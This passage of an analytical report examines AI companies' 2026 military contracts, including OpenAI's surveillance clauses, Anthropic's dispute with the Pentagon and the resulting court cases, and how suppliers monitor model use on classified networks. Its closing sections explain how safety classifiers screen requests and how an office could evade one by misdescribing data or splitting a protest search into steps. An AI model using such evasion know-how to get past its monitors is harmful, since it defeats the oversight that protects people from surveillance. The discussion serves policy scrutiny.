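In December 2025 the exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier of Anthropic's risk policy below the one it had assigned to its most capable models. The November 2026 usage policy repeats the general clause on tailored contracts, but it does not limit exceptions to particular models or list bans that every contract must keep. As written, the policy would allow Anthropic to negotiate an exception for domestic surveillance too. Its conduct in early 2026 suggests it would not do so, since it lost its military business after refusing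 to drop a contract limit on domestic surveillance.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026 and published excerpts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. The excerpts begin by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law, operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. Three limits in them bear on surveillance:

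- In intelligence activities, the handling of private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Executive Order 12333 and other named authorities, including Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose.
- The Pentagon may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities".
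- Domestic law enforcement is off limits except as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other law permit.

Critics noticed that each limit referred to existing law. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that an agency that buys massive amounts of data and lets AI analyse it may "in effect" be conducting mass surveillance, and that current law does not forbid this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*).

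On 2 March OpenAI published two additional sentences. The first begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and forbids anyone to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The second says that "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of such people, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the parties had agreed on the change after a widespread backlash but had not signed it.

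OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service, and that any work for them would need a new agreement. This commitment is weaker than it may sound, because OpenAI published no contract wording for it and the two sides can sign a new agreement whenever they like. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, wrote that she would want to work with the NSA under the right safeguards, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*.

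Excluding the intelligence agencies would not exclude intelligence work, because the military's regional commands have their own intelligence staffs. Biddle found that the February contract lets OpenAI place its engineers with those commands. The government redacted the contract's entire "System Oversight" section. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but they did not include those companies' classified-network agreements.

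The March wording was still on OpenAI's website on 26 July, with no further amendment. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) said the company's July principles also covered its existing Pentagon work. In September, an OpenAI spokesperson told Biddle that the signed agreement reflects the company's ban on mass domestic surveillance. The contract papers released so far predate the March amendment, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the amended text.

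### A protest search, clause by clause

Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of phone-location records on a million residents of one state and asks a model to list everyone who attended a protest outside the state capitol on a certain Saturday. The model has to pick out the phones that were there, find the address where each one is kept overnight, and match that address to a name. Analysts could always do this for a few phones, but doing it for thousands took more labour than most offices could spare. *All Lawful Use*, published anonymously on Astral Codex Ten, argues that the labour required was the strongest restraint on such searches.

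The search's legality is less certain than either side tends to suggest. The Defense Intelligence Agency's view of purchased location data would allow it, while Astral Codex Ten reads *Carpenter* as protecting some phone-location data even after a sale. The Privacy Act of 1974 also restricts the records that agencies may keep on how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions that include authorised law enforcement activity. An agency's lawyers would have to conclude that the act allows the search, but they would do so in private, and probably no court would review their reasoning before the search.

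If the office's lawyers approve the search, the February wording offers little protection. A search confined to one place and one afternoon is hard to call "unconstrained monitoring". The requirement of a foreign intelligence purpose might help, because attending a protest is not foreign intelligence. But it applies to "intelligence activities", and an office could meet it by saying it suspected that a foreign government had paid the organisers.

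An office that asks for the names of protesters is seeking them on purpose, so the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the March wording would not exempt its request. The words would matter if the office instead asked which people at the protest had been in contact with a foreign embassy. The model would still have to process the movements of everyone in the crowd, but the office could describe its surveillance of the Americans among them as incidental. Agencies have used this defence for decades to justify collecting Americans' messages. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card".

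The published excerpts do not define "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring". Tracking and monitoring can imply following someone over time, so an office could argue that a single question about one past day is neither. Surveillance law also uses "surveillance" more narrowly than ordinary speech does. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts the Pentagon would apply the word to compiling dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases. Carson has a conflict of interest himself, because he co-founded a political committee funded partly by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

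**"US persons and nationals".** Under the 1978 surveillance act, a US person is essentially a citizen or a lawful permanent resident. "Nationals" adds few people, mainly those born in American Samoa. A million residents would include foreign students, workers on temporary visas and people without legal status, so the office could ask the model to find the protesters in those groups and argue that the clause doesn't protect them. The model might well need to examine everyone's records to do so.

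The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the Pentagon must obey the law and also refrain from domestic surveillance. It could also mean that the Pentagon must refrain only from domestic surveillance that the law forbids, in which case the clause adds nothing. OpenAI has a good argument against the second reading, because the next sentence names commercially acquired data, and naming it would have little point if every lawful purchase remained usable. A critic can reply that this sentence records what "the Department understands", and that a party's understanding is easier to dispute than a flat prohibition.

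OpenAI also maintains that the contract refers to surveillance laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes could not loosen it. But the published excerpts give a version date only for a directive on autonomous weapons. Jain told Nolan that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the policies from changing, and Astral Codex Ten calls the company's reading highly non-standard.

OpenAI says its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, because OpenAI supplements the contract's wording with its own technical safeguards and the involvement of cleared staff. OpenAI also says the Pentagon made clear that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. This assurance depends on the two sides sharing an understanding of what is illegal. When asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercially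 available data at scale, Mulligan replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do so. The Intercept points to a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes how government bodies, including the Pentagon, collect such data.

Read plainly, the March wording forbids the original request, which the February wording did not clearly do, so the amendment was an improvement. It remains unclear whether the March wording would also forbid the same request if a careful lawyer rephrased it. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clarify matters only by releasing the contract.

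Anthropic's published policy would block the same request unless a tailored contract said otherwise or the office persuaded Anthropic that the phone users had consented. Google's would probably block it too, though the office could argue for an exception on grounds of public benefit. xAI's would prohibit it only if it were illegal.

### Lobbying and advice on surveillance law

Because so many of these clauses refer to the law, a laboratory that wants firm limits on surveillance has a reason to lobby for better statutes. In July 2026 OpenAI said that it supports legislative efforts to set safeguards on high-risk military uses of AI, including domestic surveillance, but it named no bill. In August it launched an initiative to give democratic oversight bodies tools and training for scrutinising governments' use of AI. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that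 "the law has not yet caught up" with what AI can do.

Congress is considering whether to renew Section 702 with a warrant rule and whether to require a warrant for data that agencies buy. Both decisions would affect the protest search and others like it. The four usage policies, OpenAI's principles and its July statement state no position on either. In 2017, however, Google joined other technology companies in asking Congress to narrow Section 702 before renewing it. Google did so as an email provider whose customers' messages the government could demand, so its interest differed from that of a company selling analysis to the agencies.

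A company that states no position in these documents may still be taking part in the debate. Companies also lobby through trade associations and in private meetings, and US lobbying disclosures list the subjects discussed but don't have to state which outcome the company wanted.

Suppliers can also advise the Pentagon through their contracts, a channel that ordinary lobbyists lack. Biddle reports that all four contracts of July 2025 provide for the companies to give feedback on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Google was to lead seminars on "responsible AI", and every company was to forecast the risks of coming models. Khlaaf called it a conflict of interest to rely on companies to report the risks of their own products. The Pentagon argues in the contracts that the laboratories can anticipate the next wave of models and help it avoid surprises. OpenAI has also said it will join a Pentagon working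 group of laboratories, cloud providers and officials that will cover privacy, among other subjects.

### Did sales change the rules?

If contracts had bought looser rules, one might expect the rules to loosen around the time of the contracts. The main dates are these:

| Change | Nearest known sale | Order |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024: OpenAI removes its ban on "military and warfare" uses | Pentagon award, June 2025 | Rule changed 17 months earlier |
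| June 2024: Anthropic announces exceptions for government agencies | Partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to supply them, November 2024 | Rule changed five months earlier |
| February 2025: Google drops its pledges on weapons and surveillance | Pentagon award, July 2025 | Rule changed five months earlier |
| March 2026: OpenAI adds surveillance limits to its Pentagon contract | Agreement of 27 February 2026 | Rule tightened three days later |

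In the first three cases the rule changed before the sale, so the contract itself can't have caused the change. The hope of a contract could have, since a company that wants an agency's business has a strong reason to remove a ban before it bids. The dates alone can't rule this out.

The dates alone give an incomplete account of OpenAI's ban. The seventeen-month gap is long, but OpenAI said in January 2024 that it was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, so by then the ban fitted awkwardly with its own work. OpenAI's policy changelog describes that month's revision as making the rules clearer and more specific to each service, but doesn't mention the removal of a ban on military use. The omission is some reason to be suspicious of how the company presented the change, though it doesn't establish why the company made it.

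In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge about what it would itself build or deploy. It had already won a share of a military cloud contract in December 2022, while the pledge was in force. That contract was worth up to $9 billion across four companies. Google therefore didn't need to drop the pledge to earn money from the Pentagon, although it may have needed to for work closer to weapons or intelligence. Its rule for customers hardly changed. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* banned tracking people without consent before the company rewrote it in December 2024, and it still does. The rewrite did add exceptions, although Google said it introduced no new policies.

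Other explanations fit some of these changes better than others. Geopolitics accounts for the common direction. Google's executives justified their decision by citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. But rivalry with China had been growing for years, so it explains the trend better than the date of any one change. The change of government is a plausible trigger for Google, which acted about two weeks after President Trump took office, but OpenAI and Anthropic made their changes under President Biden. Competition between laboratories could explain why it became harder for the others to hold back once one company had opened to the military. However, competition is hard to separate from the sales motive, because the companies compete partly for the agencies' business.

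Anthropic's limits have moved in both directions. An earlier version of its policy banned "covertly" tracking or surveilling individuals, and already ruled out battlefield management and predictive policing. The current policy drops the word "covertly" and explicitly covers stored data, so the general rule appears at least as strict as before. Anthropic reworded its rules on law enforcement in August 2025, a month after its Pentagon award, and said that nothing it allowed or prohibited had changed. Meanwhile, the Maven targeting system was using Claude. The published ban on battlefield management presumably did not fully apply to that work, and negotiated terms took its place.

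Usage policies may therefore be the wrong place to look for the influence of sales. The Pentagon gave all four laboratories the same $200 million ceiling in July 2025, although their published rules ranged from Anthropic's detailed bans to xAI's near silence. It had little need to change a public policy when it could negotiate different terms in a contract. The buyer's influence is explicit in exceptions and contracts. Anthropic created its exceptions so that agencies could do work its general policy forbids. OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes", a much wider permission than its ordinary customers have.

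That influence is not necessarily improper. Any negotiated term reflects what both sides want, and a foreign intelligence agency has needs that a marketing firm lacks. The March 2026 amendment also shows that other pressures can outweigh the buyer's. OpenAI had closed a deal that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "definitely rushed", and within days public criticism led OpenAI and the Pentagon to agree to stricter terms. To establish that money distorted a rule, an investigator would need dated drafts and internal messages showing who asked for a change and what reason they gave. No such records are public for the policy changes of 2024 and 2025.

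## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and what followed

In its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, the Pentagon asked for a specific concession, set a deadline and threatened a penalty. The dispute is therefore better evidence of how a supplier behaves under pressure than changes to a usage policy, which rarely reveal why a company made them. Emails and internal memos from both sides later became court evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, draws on them to give a detailed account of the negotiations.

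### Two restrictions and a new rule

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's platform partners were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While these bans were in force, the Pentagon's counter-intelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top secret work.

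The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The Pentagon was pressing Anthropic and three rival laboratories to accept the same standard, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. An administration official claimed that one of the rivals had agreed and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic.

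Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, who led the talks for the Pentagon. Amodei argued that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The argument about the law is a political judgement, on which a software company has no special expertise, but the worry about over-collection concerns how the company's own product behaves. On autonomous weapons, Anthropic objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

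### The query about the Maduro raid

US forces used Claude, through Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The official who spoke to Axios said that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been used. The official took the question to imply disapproval, because people had been shot during the raid. Anthropic's spokesperson denied this account, saying that the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon and had discussed only routine technical matters with industry partners.

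The same incident seems to have come up again in court. Michael declared that an unnamed Anthropic executive had commented to a software vendor, questioning the technology's use in an operation. Lin found no evidence showing whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or something else. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use. Nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection before the Pentagon penalised the company.

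Even on the official's account, a question asked after a raid is weak evidence that the supplier would obstruct the next one, but the Pentagon cited the question as a reason for distrust. This is a problem for any supplier with a usage policy, because a company can hardly enforce its rules without sometimes asking how customers have used its product.

### From ultimatum to designation

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk. Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions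 by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised that bar.

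OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours. In an internal message that The Information later published, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater".

The formal designation, dated 3 March, rested on a four-page memo by Michael. He complained that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought an "approval role" in operations, become hostile in the press and questioned the use of its technology. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin found this email difficult to reconcile with the memo's description of an "unacceptable national security threat".

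Michael's role also created a conflict of interest on the agency's side. Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before such a designation. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. A negotiator who wants a concession has a reason to see the other side's refusal as a threat. Michael told the court that a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for AI assessments, but he did not claim that the regulation had changed.

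### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Key verbs | "Sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function", "otherwise subvert" | The same, but with "extract data" added and "manipulate" in place of "subvert" |
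| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, two to one |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

Lin read Section 3252 as aimed at covert acts such as hacking, and held that it does not cover open disagreement over contract terms. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during an operation. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other laboratory's. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's public criticism. Lin decided that officials had not shown they would have imposed the same penalties for the refusal alone, and that the penalties therefore violated the First Amendment. Officials had also given Anthropic no chance to respond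 before they imposed the penalties, and had failed to tell Congress what milder measures they had considered.

The case in Washington was narrower. It concerned the Pentagon's order excluding Claude from its supply chain, issued "after Anthropic refused to relax contractual prohibitions", in the words of the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao, who joined it, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

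Anthropic had argued that the 2018 act covers only hostile conduct, but the majority disagreed. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition implies a bad motive, so on this reading a supplier can pose a supply chain risk simply by enforcing a limit on what its product may do. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case and criticises the ruling. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, by Frazier (2026), likewise objects that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

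Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that, on free speech, the majority held that the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal to agree to contract terms, not from its speech. Some of the chronology supports this, because Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years and the penalties came only after it refused. Other evidence supports Lin. The restrictions had been in force for two years without causing a security concern, and Michael complained repeatedly in his memo about Anthropic's public statements. The courts were also judging different measures. A dispute over contract terms might explain why the Pentagon would remove Claude from its own systems, but it does not explain a ban covering every federal agency nearly as well.

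Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 act as a defence against "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She objected that, on the majority's reading, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it will enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. On that reading, the Pentagon could later designate a company that replaces Anthropic if the company writes a surveillance limit into its contract and means to enforce it. A limit that the company does not mean to enforce would not expose it to designation, but would protect nobody. The Pentagon's agreement to a limit gives little lasting protection, since it had also accepted Anthropic's limits for two years.

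On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings favouring the executive. In the California case, both sides agreed to pause the government's appeal against Lin's March preliminary order until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The litigation continued in November, with no sign of a settlement.

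For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its information systems, including those that contractors supply. Lin's ruling blocks the wider penalties, so civilian agencies can still buy Claude and military contractors can use it in unrelated work.

### The phase-out and the NSA

It is unclear exactly when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. Trump's six-month deadline was 27 August. A memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer in early March allowed 180 days, which ran out at the start of September. But Michael aimed to move the last tenth of the classified work by the end of September.

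Lin suspended the president's order and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March, but the Pentagon's technology chief said the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. The Pentagon could point to the separate designation under the 2018 act, which Lin's order did not cover. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend that designation. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

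According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the March notice, but government lawyers later told Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. Lin's March order did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude and allowed it to change suppliers by lawful means.

The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos in April, according to news reports that Lin cited. White House officials met Amodei the same month to discuss working together on the model. Lin considered this inconsistent with any real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its products. The government could answer that an agency may study or use a risky tool under controls that would be impractical across the whole military, but it gave the court no evidence to explain the contradiction.

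By 23 June, parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5, as DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026). The headline links the loss to the supply chain dispute, but another possible cause is the export-control order, which had led Anthropic to disable the model for its customers eleven days earlier. In either case, a conflict between the US government and Anthropic deprived an intelligence agency of a tool it had chosen to use.

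### The Pentagon's case

A commander can't stop in the middle of a fast-moving operation to ask a software company for permission. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Even if the company replied quickly, an officer might have to reveal a secret operation to explain why the exception was needed. The official who spoke to Axios said there was a large grey area around what the two bans covered, and that negotiating individual uses with a supplier was unworkable.

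The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington, argued that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or condition access can endanger an operation even if the vendor intends no sabotage. The institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that decisions about war must rest with officials who answer to the president and the public. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

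The Pentagon replies that the Constitution, the surveillance statutes and its own directives already restrict its surveillance. Hegseth asked for access for every "LAWFUL purpose", which would give agencies no contractual right to use Claude illegally. A supplier's extra ban would therefore affect only surveillance that the law permits, and the company would be overruling elected officials' choices. Anthropic's commercial success strengthens this argument. The official admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government work, so the company's rules could have constrained the military more than a weaker competitor's would.

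Part of this case applies better to trained refusals than to contract clauses. Katsas accepted the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to a Reuters report in Defense News. A contractual ban can't shut down a model, and neither side disputed before Lin that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. A model trained to refuse could still do so when someone urgently needed it. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon used a separate version and tested each model before installing it.

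### Anthropic's case

Anthropic said that it had never objected to a particular operation, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The company wanted two general rules, known to both sides before any operation began. Lin found no evidence that it had sought any other role in operational decisions, and Michael's "approval role" referred to the offer of exceptions to these rules. A rule with exceptions gives the customer more freedom than a flat ban, but the customer has to phone the company to request one, which the Pentagon objected to.

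Anthropic's staff also had practical knowledge that the Pentagon lacked, because they had trained and tested Claude. They believed it made too many mistakes to kill people without supervision. A manufacturer that knows its product is unsafe for some purpose would normally say so in the contract. Anthropic's case on surveillance depends on gaps in the law, such as the one for purchased data, that a promise to obey the law does not close.

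Finally, the Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic without designating it. Anthropic had offered to help replace Claude, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy from whomever it liked. Suppliers are likewise free to decline a sale. The argument that no designation was needed is convincing against the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the safety of military systems. It is weaker against the Pentagon's concern about subcontractors, because Claude could return to the Pentagon's systems inside another company's product. The government raised that concern in court, but Michael's memo had not mentioned it.

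### Independence, reputation and deterrence

Anthropic's refusal after hearing the threat is the best evidence that it kept its independence. The company estimated in a declaration that the full penalties would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic was trying to win a lawsuit when it made this estimate, but the government did not rebut it. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the dispute. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

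Actual losses were probably smaller, because Lin suspended most of the penalties within a month. Anthropic has said that the designation cost it billions in lost business, a stronger claim than the forecast in its declaration. A loss of three billion dollars, for example, would be less than 5 per cent of a year's sales at its third-quarter pace. The risk must have looked larger in February, when the company was smaller and did not know how a judge would rule.

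Anthropic's independence also had limits. It had already agreed to drop most of its restrictions, and it was still exchanging drafts with Michael after Hegseth announced the designation. Without the wording of those drafts, it is hard to tell whether a final deal would have kept the surveillance limit intact.

A refusal can be sincere and also serve a company's reputation. Anthropic markets itself as the careful laboratory, and Amodei made its case in a long essay, a newspaper interview and a public statement while the talks continued. Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for "public relations". Giving way might have led some staff to leave, since a source told Axios of unease among its engineers about working with the Pentagon. Government lawyers cited reports of its revenue growth in April and June as evidence that the designation had not harmed it. Lin gave those reports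 little weight because her order had already suspended most of the penalties. The reports also do not show that customers came to Anthropic because it refused. A company thinking only about money would have had good reason to sign in February, because the threatened loss from refusing was large and specific and the possible gain was vague.

There is strong evidence that officials wanted to deter others. Lin concluded that they meant to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably as a warning to other AI companies and defence contractors. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. Employees of leading AI companies warned that the penalties would discourage experts from discussing the dangers of AI.

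Evidence that the penalty changed other suppliers' behaviour is weaker. Before Hegseth designated anyone, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their ordinary guardrails for the Pentagon's unclassified work, and at least one had reportedly accepted "all lawful purposes". OpenAI's surveillance amendment came days after Hegseth announced the designation, so a supplier could evidently still win a limit. The agreements of May 2026, which set a standard of "lawful operational use", may show that the penalty deterred suppliers, but most companies may have been willing to sign anyway.

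The D.C. Circuit's ruling could matter more in future negotiations. Before 2026, a laboratory that insisted on a surveillance limit risked losing a contract worth less than one per cent of its present revenue. If the ruling stands, such a laboratory also risks being excluded from the Pentagon's systems and from the products that other contractors build for those systems.

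## What a supplier can know about use on classified networks

A supplier that wins a limit on surveillance still has to find out whether the agency keeps to it. In February 2026, shortly before Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, a source familiar with the talks said the company was confident that the military had always complied with its usage policy, according to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic told a court that it could not directly see how the military was using Claude. Whether any supplier can vouch for an agency's compliance depends on where the model runs and who may read what analysts type into it.

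### Where a request goes

When someone uses a commercial chatbot, each request goes over the internet to computers that the laboratory owns or rents. Classifiers, smaller programs trained to recognise prohibited requests, screen the text before or while the model answers. The laboratory usually keeps a log for a limited time, and its staff can read the exchanges that the classifiers flag. It can suspend the account, adjust the classifiers the same day or replace the model. Some large customers negotiate for the laboratory to keep no logs, so even its knowledge of commercial use is incomplete.

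When an analyst used Claude in the Maven targeting system, Palantir's software passed the request to a copy of Claude inside the classified network. According to Fortune (2026), Palantir and Amazon Web Services operated the secure platforms and cloud services that hosted the model. Anthropic had no access to the copy after supplying it. A monitoring tool gave each request a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded in August. Any fuller log would also stay inside the network. To read one, a person needs a security clearance and a "need to know", which is a work-related reason that the agency accepts. Some of Anthropic's staff had top secret clearances, but a clearance alone does not give them access to an agency's logs.

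Anthropic could not update the installed model either. To change Claude's behaviour, it had to train a new version, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon tested before approving it. Anthropic did not run or supervise those tests. It could decline to supply the next version but could not recall the installed one. By the time the two sides argued the case in full, the Pentagon's remaining technical worry was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

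Training was therefore Anthropic's best chance to influence how Claude behaved, but the public knows little about that training. The company publishes a "constitution" describing the values it wants Claude to have, including a readiness to refuse requests that would help concentrate power illegitimately. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) points out that it covers only general-access models. Anthropic told Time magazine that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution".

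Most of this account of Anthropic's access comes from a sworn declaration by the head of its public-sector business. The government had a strong incentive to challenge the declaration but instead relied on part of it. Other accounts differ. In February an unnamed source told Fox News that Anthropic "has visibility into classified and unclassified usage" (*AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*). The blog post *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by thezvi, describes classifiers that could refuse requests and Anthropic engineers who could monitor queries. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, denies that the company had "direct visibility", but this does not rule out that it learned about use from partners or from what its engineers saw while setting up the system.

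The sworn version is more reliable, but each version helped Anthropic when it appeared. In February the company wanted to reassure people that its rules were working. In April it had to show that it could not sabotage a military operation, which was easier to argue if it could see and control little.

### OpenAI's three safeguards

OpenAI claims to have a better view of how its models are used. When it announced its Pentagon agreement in February, it wrote that the arrangement would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines, including the one against mass domestic surveillance. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*, the company told reporters in May that the classified-network deal on the Pentagon's new list was the same agreement, so the February announcement is still the fullest public account of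 its safeguards.

OpenAI deploys its models only in the cloud, so they run in data centres and not on "edge" devices, such as a computer aboard a drone. This allows OpenAI's other safeguards to operate and makes it harder to build the model into a weapon that works without a connection. It does little to prevent surveillance, because an agency searching millions of location records would use a data centre anyway.

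A classifier that OpenAI runs and updates would probably catch an office that asked for the names of everyone at a protest. But the office could upload a table of numbered phones, ask where each one spends the night, and then use other software to match the addresses to names. An analyst tracking a foreign militia might send the same request. A classifier strict enough to stop the office would also stop the analyst, whose work the contract allows.

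Amodei made a similar objection in the internal message that called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". As The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* summarises it, a model lacks information about whether the data it receives concerns Americans or foreigners, or whether those people consented to its collection, and a user can often get past a refusal by misdescribing the data. Amodei had reason to criticise the deal, since he ran a competitor that had just lost its Pentagon business. The objection still holds, because a classifier's output depends only on the text and data it receives. A classifier could check a label recording each dataset's source and the legal authority for collecting it, but the agency would write that label.

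Amodei wrote that late in the talks the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Anthropic refused because the phrase described the use it feared most. If the Pentagon had accepted the phrase, Anthropic would also have had no technical means of checking whether the Pentagon obeyed it. The phrase could still have mattered by giving a cautious Pentagon lawyer grounds to turn down a request.

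When breaches are rare, even a good classifier raises more alerts than there are breaches. Suppose analysts send a million requests, 100 of which break the surveillance limit, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of the breaches but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other requests. It will raise about 10,100 alerts, and fewer than one in a hundred will concern a real breach. Someone with a clearance therefore has to read the alerts. In its announcement, OpenAI does not explain who receives them or whether they leave the network.

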